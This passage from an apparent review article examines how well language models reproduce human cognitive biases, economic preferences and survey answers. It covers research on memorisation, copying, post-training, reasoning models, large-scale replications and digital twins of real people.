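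Horton and colleagues tested language models on games devised by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player chooses how to divide money. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 each over an unequal division with a higher total. Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximise the total, while Llama 3 70B made more selfish choices. None of the models closely matched people's choices, although the published results were almost certainly in the models' training text.

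Horton and colleagues then created three personas, which each cared only about equality, the total payoff or their own payoff, and looked for the mixture that best matched people's choices. For GPT-4o, it was 10% equality, 37% total payoff and 53% self-interest. They tested the mixtures on more complicated games that they had not used to choose them. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, so a typical error in the share of players choosing an option fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. The simulations improved but were still far too inaccurate for predicting how people would divide money. The mixtures also don't show how common each motive is among people, because those for the other three models contained nobody who cared only about equality.

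Groups of simulated participants can also agree too much. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated an experiment in which groups choose a rule for distributing income before learning how rich or poor each member will be. Like human groups, the AI groups favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off. But they chose this rule far more often than human groups did, and the results varied with the model and the language of the persona prompt.

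Models disagree more about refusing to help a person with a bad reputation than about refusing to help someone with a good one. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Nearly all the models approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. Most also approved of helping a person with a bad reputation. Some condemned refusing to help such a person, while others, often newer and larger models, accepted it. For nearly all the models, verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by the people's names.

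Pires and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone adopts a model's verdicts and tends to copy the most successful strategy. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, cooperation was about 51% under a rule that condemns every refusal to help and 75% under one that excuses refusing to help a person with a bad reputation. It reached 96% under a stricter rule that also condemns helping such a person. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the strictest rule, and its version led to almost no cooperation when people formed their own opinions of one another. Under such a rule, someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad looks bad to everyone who considers that person good. These figures come from equations, on the assumption that people accept a model's moral verdicts without question.

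### Norms for a model that acts for someone

People judge a model that acts on someone's behalf somewhat differently from how they would judge the person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom how appropriate it was to give another player each possible share of £10. In one version a person decided, and in the other the person delegated the decision to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for choosing the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others approved of instead of their own opinion.

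Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both versions. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model made them. The largest difference, for giving away £4, was 0.21 on a four-point scale from −1 to 1. That is about a third of the 0.67 gap between adjacent answers.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged a game in which one player offers to divide money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person. They were more tolerant of rejecting a model's offer than a person's when it gave the other player more than half, but not when it was stingy. An AI agent that divided money exactly as people do could therefore meet more disapproval and more rejections than a person would, and a simulation of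 people bargaining with each other would not predict this.

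## Where the biases come from and how training changes them

A language model that turns down a favourable bet on a coin toss could be repeating an answer from an experiment described in its training text. It could be copying behaviour that its training text or prompt attributes to people. Or it could have a general tendency to give losses extra weight, as many people seem to. All three explanations predict the same answer to the textbook question, so researchers need other questions to tell them apart.

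| Explanation | New scenario with the same structure | Text that reports the opposite behaviour | Condition that changes the bias in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited experiment | Bias disappears or changes unpredictably | Textbook answer stays the same | No effect, unless the published study included the condition |
| Copied behaviour | Bias appears if some text describes people in similar situations | Bias reverses | No effect, unless some text describes one |
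| General tendency | Bias appears in the same direction | Little effect | Bias changes as it does in people |

The explanations can all be true of one model, each for a different bias. Copying is also hard to distinguish from a general tendency, because a model learns nearly everything it knows about people from text. The test in the last column is the hardest, and models have often failed it. In Pilli and Nallur's study, for example, models did not reliably reproduce the effect of a demanding conversation.

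### Recited answers

The clearest sign of recitation comes from Jev, the decision model that returns a probability for each option. In October 2026, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reported its answers to a well-known probability problem, which describes a woman and asks whether she is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, yet many people choose it. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times, but when the researchers changed the person, the job and the group, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence above 94%. Across 30 problems of this kind, it made the error in 54% of 15,000 responses.

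Reciting memorized text can make a model seem less biased as well as more biased. Published discussions of a famous reasoning problem usually include the solution, so a model that remembers them will look more rational than it is.

Jev's other answers don't fit this explanation as well. It solved each of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers 500 times out of 500, in both the original and rewritten forms. It also showed traces of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent. Mentioning past spending raised Jev's probability of investing further from 1% to about 6.5% in the original problem, and from 0% to about 9% in an edited one, although it still chose not to invest all 2,000 times.

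Jev showed a weak version of another human bias, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. When it read the total of two dice before recommending a prison sentence for a shoplifter, its recommendation was 0.30 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. The difference was 2.53 months in an earlier study of legal professionals, who threw the dice themselves. Checking one bias for memorisation therefore reveals little about the others, even in the same model.

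Recitation can't fully explain framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand found effects too large to come from the disease problem alone. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles similar to the classic ones, and the conversational models' choices still depended heavily on whether the outcomes appeared as gains or losses.

### Copying what people are said to do

Researchers can test for copying by inventing a behaviour, so that the model has no published result to repeat. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. They described two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that could be exchanged one to one. They told the models that people treated the currencies differently and preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In half of the runs, the stated preference was for Tanas instead. The model then chose between a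 lottery, with even chances of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a sure amount of one currency.

The currencies were equal in value, so the lottery was worth exactly 10 units, the same as a sure 10 in either currency. When offered a sure 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants accepted it only in the currency that people favoured. A sure 5 was worth half as much as the lottery, yet 17% accepted it only in that currency.

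Following the crowd can be sensible if people might have an unknown reason for their preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a version in which people's choices revealed no preference. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The models still favoured Tenits, with an effect size of 0.72. The effect in the first version was similar, although the paper reports it as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. In its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the choices as evidence that people preferred the currency they chose.

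Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied people's choices without working out what those choices revealed. But the prompt still stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and described each choice as a preference. A human reader might also have concluded that Tenits were more popular, and the study had no human participants for comparison. The favoured currency came first in the examples and the lottery, so a preference for whatever came first could have contributed to the result.

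The next experiment tested whether the models would copy loss aversion. The prompt described an invented study of six coin tosses, each of which paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. In a loss-averse version, most people refused to risk $4 or more. In a gain-seeking version, most people accepted every toss except the one that cost $7. The study had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then decided whether to accept the same six tosses. The table gives the strength of loss aversion (λ) in their choices and the λ calculated in the same way from the majority's answers, counting an even split at $3 as acceptance.

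| Reported behaviour | Reported sample | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Majority's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Loss-averse | 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Gain-seeking | 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gain-seeking | 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Qwen's values almost exactly match the majority's, so it was probably repeating the majority's answer to each toss. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but much less. Neither result fits the idea that the models have strong loss aversion of their own, because the reported behaviour largely determined Qwen's λ, and GPT-4o's λ was close to 1 in the gain-seeking version.

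The size of the reported sample made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as another sign of shallow copying, because a small sample can be misleading. However, in the loss-averse version, 75% of people refused to risk $6 to win $6. Even in a sample of 43 people, that is nearly four standard errors from an even split. A reader with no other information should make the same best guess from either sample, but be less sure of it with the smaller one.

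In the final experiment, the models read real research on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without any text. It rose to 1.79 after the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports an average of 1.96 in people, but only to 1.52 after the full paper. After Yechiam and Zeif's abstract, which reports almost no loss aversion, GPT-4o's λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.05 after Yechiam and Zeif's abstract to 1.17 after the one by Brown and colleagues.

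Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the prompt included an abstract and told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that followed this instruction would have had to answer much like the people in the abstract. Putting an abstract in a model's prompt is also different from training the model on it. And GPT-4o had little loss aversion by default, although its training text must have contained many descriptions of it.

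Another experiment avoids the problem with the instruction. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Some prompts told the model to act as a rational investor. Others added a summary of prospect theory and told the model to avoid the mistakes the theory describes. On three questions based on the theory, this addition lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. It also seemed to raise the share of human-like answers by about 20 points, though that estimate is less certain. Obedience can't explain these results, because the prompts asked for rational answers.

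A model may copy background material from a persona prompt into its answers. If a company includes last year's survey results, for example, its simulated customers may simply repeat them. Asking the questions together can limit this copying. When GPT-4o answered all six coin tosses at once instead of one at a time, the invented study affected its choice only when the possible gain and loss were equal.

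### How post-training changes the fit

Copying from text is what base models learn to do, and post-training then changes which answers they favour. The transcripts that Binz and colleagues used to compare base and post-trained models form a collection called Psych-201, with almost 26 million responses from hundreds of experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. For each response, the model reads everything that came before it and assigns a probability, p, to what the person actually did. The score is the average penalty over N responses:

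penalty = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower penalty means a closer fit. Qwen2.5 72B had the best result, 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the person's actual response.

Binz and colleagues found a small decline in models trained to follow instructions, with an average effect size of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over these generations, so worse base models don't explain the widening gap.

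The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. On reasoning tasks, post-training may teach a model to give correct answers instead of the human errors it learned as a base model.

Post-training also tends to make answers more uniform, but this can't be the only cause of the worse fit, because the model's top choices matched people's choices less often too. Making the most likely answer even more likely would leave the top choice unchanged, so post-training must sometimes change which answer is most likely.

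General damage to the model's abilities is not a good explanation either, because a damaged model should also have done worse on one-shot games and choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people better than their base versions in 57 of 71 comparisons on the games and 62 of 90 on the lotteries. The base versions' advantage in games of many rounds was also greater among larger models, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to small ones.

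Post-training can also increase bias, so a post-trained model is not simply a more rational version of its base model. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* cites 2024 work by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, which found that instruction training could strengthen some biases, including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 to test persona prompts. Before each transcript, they put an imaginary interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individual responses, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. It made no difference even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

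This null result applies when the model already has the person's earlier responses. Once it has fifty of a participant's choices between two slot machines, adding the participant's age may help little. A market researcher usually has no such record, so a persona prompt may be more useful. But the result undermines the idea that a few personal details are enough to turn a general model into a model of a particular person.

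### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

At first sight, Bini and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Binz and colleagues found. They asked 12 models 16 classic questions, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble or wait for a larger reward, and ten were about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. They counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human answer. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, from older to newer models and from smaller to larger ones.

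| Questions and comparison | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, newer against older | −23 | +27 |
| Preferences, larger against smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) |
| Beliefs, newer against older | +41 | −33 |
| Beliefs, larger against smaller | +24 | −16 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most striking example, giving mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions.

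Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Memorisation could also produce this split. The questions came from published studies, which larger models should memorise better, and the literature gives the correct answers to belief questions but mostly describes what people choose in preference questions. In the bonus problems that Kahneman and Tversky used to demonstrate the effect of the reference point, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human pair of answers in all 100 runs, whereas real people's answers varied much more.

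The comparison by size is also uncertain. Bini and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

Two further experiments relied less on famous questions. In one, models saw a graph of a random series and predicted its next values. Each value kept a fixed share of the previous one, plus some noise. People tend to overestimate this share, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The larger models estimated it fairly accurately when predicting one step ahead. The researchers had generated the series themselves, so the result supports the finding on beliefs and doesn't depend on memorisation.

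In the same experiment, explaining how the series worked made the larger models' forecasts more biased, whereas it had not changed people's forecasts in the original study. The bias therefore probably arises differently in models and people, even when its direction is the same.

The other experiment tested preferences by showing models share-price charts and asking how much to invest. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models came closer to this pattern. By their main measure, however, only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such shares. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less in them, though the reduction was greater in their smaller versions. This is weak support for the claim that larger models have more humanlike preferences.

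The results of Bini and Binz can both be right because they made different comparisons. Binz and colleagues compared each post-trained model with its own base model, while Bini and colleagues compared post-trained models only with one another. A new post-trained model can match people better than an old one and still match them less well than its own base model does.

The two scoring methods can also rank the same models differently. Suppose 70% of people give an irrational answer, while model A gives it 60% of the time and model B 99% of the time. Bini's method counts B as more human-like, by 99% to 60%. Under Binz's method, the average penalty is 0.63 for A and 1.39 for B, and a perfect match would score 0.61. B does much worse because it assigns only a 1% probability to the answer that 30% of people give.

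A similar explanation can account for Shapira and colleagues' lottery result. They measured the correlation between a model's probabilities and the share of people choosing each lottery, which can be high even if all the probabilities are too extreme. Post-trained models might therefore rank lotteries by popularity more accurately but still receive a larger penalty for their predictions of individual choices.

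The findings on belief questions mostly agree. In Bini's study, newer models gave more correct answers and fewer human-like ones, which fits the large gap Binz found on reasoning tasks.

The trend towards human-like preferences may not have lasted. The models Bini studied date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models became common. By June 2026, most of the newer models that Marks and Vollberg tested chose gambles largely by average payoff.

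### Whether reasoning removes bias

In Ge and colleagues' study, neither the order of the options nor their framing had much effect on the reasoning models' choices. To find the cause, the researchers compared open models from the same family. Qwen2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model after instruction training, but its mathematical version chose almost entirely by average payoff. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 differed from their conversational versions in much the same way. Training for mathematical reasoning therefore seems to be the key factor.

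Ge and colleagues also examined models saved at different stages of post-training. The later stages, which use human preferences or automatic checks of answers, had no systematic effect. Ge and colleagues hypothesize that most of the difference arises earlier, when a model learns from worked examples.

Asking a conversational model to explain itself does not adequately replace this training. Most models chose more rationally when they gave a one-sentence reason, but a longer mathematical explanation often made their choices less rational than the short one did. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning in four small models. Their choices generally became more consistent, but the effect on risk aversion was mixed and position bias grew. On the study's scale, where 0 means no preference for either position, Llama 3.1 8B's bias rose from 0.17 to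 2.63. Qwen3 8B's went from 0.31 to −1.14, which means it switched to favouring the other position.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against reasoning as a remedy for bias. Kraishan gave seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score was the shift in a model's answer between the two versions, as a share of the scale, and was positive when the answer shifted in the same direction as human answers do.

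In all four families, the reasoning models had slightly larger shifts, regardless of direction, than their non-reasoning counterparts. The average difference was 0.031, which could easily be chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly went in the human direction, with a score of 0.163. Framing clearly went in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.336.

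Different tasks probably explain why this result differs from that of Ge and colleagues, even though both studies included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A model can work out the average payoff of a gamble, and the calculation gives the same result whatever the wording. No such calculation can settle how strongly to recommend a business plan, so extra reasoning may not correct the bias. An earlier comparison, *The Bias is in the Details*, likewise found that two reasoning models resisted framing better but did no better on other biases.

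Another problem is that Kraishan's measure treats every shift between the two versions of a decision as a bias, on the grounds that both versions contain the same relevant information. The loss-aversion questions produced the largest average shift, −0.586, but Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who follows average payoffs would also shift in this way. Such a decision-maker would not shift if the relevant information were the same, so some of what the study counts as bias could be rational choice. These questions probably account for at least a third of the overall average shift, so a reasoning model could have become more rational and received a worse score.

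The amount of reasoning was also small. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer at every limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used roughly the same amount at every limit. The study therefore shows that a little reasoning doesn't reliably remove these biases, but it doesn't show what much more reasoning would do.

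Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may slightly reduce anchoring. When Kraishan tried this, the average score fell on all five anchoring questions. But the reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

A model's account of its reasoning is not good evidence of how it made a choice. Bini and colleagues asked models to label each of their answers as intuitive or analytical. On preference questions, answers labeled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The rational-investor prompt made the analytical label more common, and Bini and colleagues infer that the prompt worked partly by changing how the models reasoned. But the required format put the choice before the label. Since a model generates text in order, the label could not have influenced the choice and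 may only describe it after the fact.

### Training a model on human choices

Ordinary post-training rewards helpful or correct answers, whereas Centaur's extra training rewarded it for predicting what people do. It was trained on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts that later became part of Psych-201, which is more than three times as large. On experiments outside that training data, Binz and colleagues measured an average gain in fit with an effect size of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

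The gain on new experiments is evidence against Centaur simply reciting, because it could not have memorised those transcripts during its extra training. But the new experiments may have been similar to the old ones, since the transcripts have the same format and psychologists reuse the same basic designs with new stories and prizes. Good predictions on another version of a familiar learning task are weaker evidence that Centaur has learned a general human tendency than good predictions on an unfamiliar kind of decision.

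An average over many experiments is also little help for judging a single bias. Psych-201 covers word recognition, memory and learning from rewards as well as risky choice, so Centaur could improve on most of these and still exaggerate the framing effect or miss loss aversion. To establish that it reproduces a bias, researchers would have to compare it directly with people on new scenarios, including conditions that strengthen or weaken the bias in humans.

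A model can predict a person's next response without using the same mental process. Horowitz and Plonsky's models chose a risky option about as often as people did, but reacted differently to recent losses. A model trained on whole sequences of human choices has a better chance of learning such reactions, because training penalizes it for every response it fails to predict. But it could still predict them from patterns in the transcripts that play no part in how people decide.

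Predicting responses in a transcript is also easier than simulating a participant from the beginning. In the Psych-201 test, the model is given the person's real earlier choices before each prediction, so a mistake on one trial doesn't affect the next. A simulated participant has only its own earlier answers to continue from. If it reacts too strongly to an early loss, that reaction becomes part of the history for every later choice, and the errors can build up over the session.

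## How well models reproduce whole studies and particular people

Whether a model reproduces a bias in a single test can depend on the scenario the researcher chose. To find out how often simulations get the right result, some researchers have repeated dozens of published experiments with simulated participants. Others have built digital twins of real people and compared each twin's answers with the real person's.

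### Many experiments at once

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), in *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments*, repeated 156 published studies in psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Up to 81% of the main effects went in the same direction as in people. But where the original study found no effect, up to 83% of the simulated results were statistically significant. On socially sensitive topics, the success rate fell from 77% to 42%.

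Given these figures, a statistically significant result in a simulation is, by itself, almost no evidence that people would show the same effect. Suppose a company simulates 200 messages, of which 100 would change people's answers and 100 would not. At the highest reported rates, 81 of the effective messages and 83 of the ineffective ones would appear to work. The comparison is rough, because the two rates may come from different models and some of the human studies probably missed small, real effects. The false positives arise partly because, when simulated answers hardly vary, even a tiny difference between conditions is statistically significant.

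The predicted size of an effect is more useful. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4, from 2023, simulate Americans who saw each version of the experimental material, then compared the answers between versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so leaked results in the training data can't fully explain it.

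GPT-4 also predicted effects around twice their real size, according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Halving the predictions would correct a uniform error of this kind, but errors in simulated results can be less regular. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 12 studies in HumanStudy-Bench effect by effect, using ten models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 nano. Where people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size.

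Most, but not all, of those errors were overestimates. In one of the original studies, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves. The median gap in the simulations was 0.63 points, so halving it would have increased the error.

The choice of studies probably explains much of the difference between this success rate and the 81% that Cui and colleagues report. They used scenario experiments, in which people read a short text and say what they would think or do. HumanStudy-Bench also includes strategic games, which many models handle badly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to act as a human participant, the average probability that its responses supported the same conclusion as the human data was 0.62 on the social psychology studies but 0.26 on the games.

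Companies often want to choose among many versions of one message, which is harder than telling strong effects from weak ones across unrelated topics. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This is probably partly because interventions with the same aim tend to have similar effects, so small errors can change their ranking. An inexpensive forecast about as accurate as a panel of experts is still useful for deciding what to test on people, especially alongside human forecasts. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave better predictions than either alone.

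### The right effect with the wrong spread

An effect is a difference between averages, so a simulation can reproduce it and still get the range of human choices wrong. The 11–20 money request game makes that range easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 more. Someone who ignores the bonus asks for 20, someone who expects the other player to do that asks for 19, and so on, so a request indicates how many steps ahead a player has reasoned. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, 62% of players asked for 17 or 18.

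Game theory predicts a different spread. Asking for 20 always earns 20, while asking for 19 earns, on average:

19 + 20 × P(other player asks for 20)

The two requests are equally good only if the other player asks for 20 exactly 5% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only about 7% of people asked for either.

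Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, found that nearly all the models and methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices. Most of the models usually asked for 19 or 20, which made their choices less strategic than people's and even further from the equilibrium. The failures also varied unpredictably with details such as the prompt's language and assigned role. These tests predate the models of 2026, but they show that a simulation's errors don't always make people look too rational.

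Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar mismatch in operations management, the study of how businesses handle things like stock, queues and suppliers. They repeated nine experiments with models including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, none in a reasoning mode. In one experiment, people who have to order stock before they know the demand tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of effects like this, but their answers were distributed differently from people's, partly because the answers varied too much or too little.

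A business that uses simulated managers for planning needs them to reproduce the variation in real managers' orders as well as the average. Suppose half of real managers order 40 units and half order 80, while every simulated manager orders 60. The average is correct, but a supplier that sets aside 60 units for each manager will run short for half of them.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Step-by-step reasoning brought the distributions closer together in some experiments and pushed them further apart in others. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings worked more consistently, but finding good settings required human answers to compare with.

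### Digital twins of particular people

Digital twins could, in principle, restore the missing variety, because each is given different information. The most comprehensive public dataset for building them is Twin-2K-500, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. Just over 2,000 Americans answered 500 questions in four sessions that took almost two and a half hours in total. Of these questions, 279 concerned personality, 85 tested cognitive ability and 48 came from experiments on biases. The rest covered prices, economic preferences and demographics.

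Building one of these twins requires no further training. The software puts the questions the person was asked and their answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt, followed by a new questionnaire with the answers left out. The model then fills in the new questionnaire as that person.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, politics, news and hiring algorithms. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The researchers scored accuracy by distance, so a near miss earned partial credit:

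accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between twins and people, which is high if the people who give high answers have twins that also give high answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
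|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but the model achieved 88% of that gain with no information about the person and 98% with only the 14 demographic facts. Adding the other 486 answers raised the score by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance.

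Those extra answers improved the correlation, though a correlation of 0.2 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

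The twins also estimated averages poorly. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. That number is too high because they squared the average error instead of averaging the squared errors, and the correct number is at most eight.

Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in experiments. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

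Part of the difficulty is that 500 questionnaire answers contain little information about how someone will respond to an unrelated question. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model to predict responses to each new question from the same 500 answers, using other participants' responses as training data. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did when trained on about 180 people, although they had no human answers to the new question. By that standard, GPT-4.1 made good use of the information it had.

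### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers. Two of these are insufficient individuation, where the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, and stereotyping, where they relied too much on demographics. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the person's, but only 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information and 0.132 from the answer it gave with demographics alone.

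These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. People's answers reflect passing moods and careless mistakes that can't be predicted from the prompt, while two answers from the same model share its tendencies. So even an excellent set of predictions would be closer to another set from the same model than to people's answers.

Good predictions should also vary less than the answers they predict. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions that minimise squared error have a fifth of the human standard deviation. Until digital twins predict individuals much better, they can't both minimise the error for each person and reproduce how much people's answers vary.

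Peng and colleagues call the third distortion representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Moderates may be easier to match because they probably answer nearer the middle of each scale, where a wrong guess can't be as far off.

The fourth distortion was ideological. The twins' answers were more favourable to both humanity and technology than people's answers were. The twins expressed more trust in others and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also expressed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern that targeted advertising invades privacy. An employer that used twins to learn how applicants feel about automated screening would probably underestimate their objections.

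Hyper-rationality, the last of the five, is the most relevant to cognitive biases. On questions with correct answers, including some about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge, even though each prompt contained the person's own answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability. The twins also did not show two well-known effects in how people choose between products. In the attraction effect, adding an option clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes.

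The results on defaults suggest that the twins' human-like biases may come from training leakage. The twins strongly preferred the pre-selected option in a famous published experiment but showed no such preference in a new one. A researcher's choice of experiments would therefore have determined whether the twins seemed to share the human bias or to be too rational.

### Why 85% and 0.20 can both be right

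The best-known result in favour of digital twins, reported by Joon Sung Park's team in 2024, looks much better. Twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans reached 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Twins with only demographic information already reached about 70% on the same scale, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

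The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. In the revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues report plain accuracy, the share of exact matches. The last column of the table divides each figure by people's own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches | Relative accuracy |
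|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twins with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twins with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twins with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that gives everyone the same answer thus reaches a relative accuracy of 75%. The interviews made a real difference, but judging the twins against a baseline of zero instead of 75% greatly overstates how much they capture about each person.

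The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, while Park's team in 2024 calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 6, 4 and 2, Ben answers 7, 3 and 1, and both their twins answer 6, 4 and 2. Across the questions, the correlation is 1 for Ann and 0.98 for Ben, because their answers fall from the first question to the last, as their twins' answers do. But the twins are identical, so they contain no information about how Ann and Ben differ. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the comparison between people.

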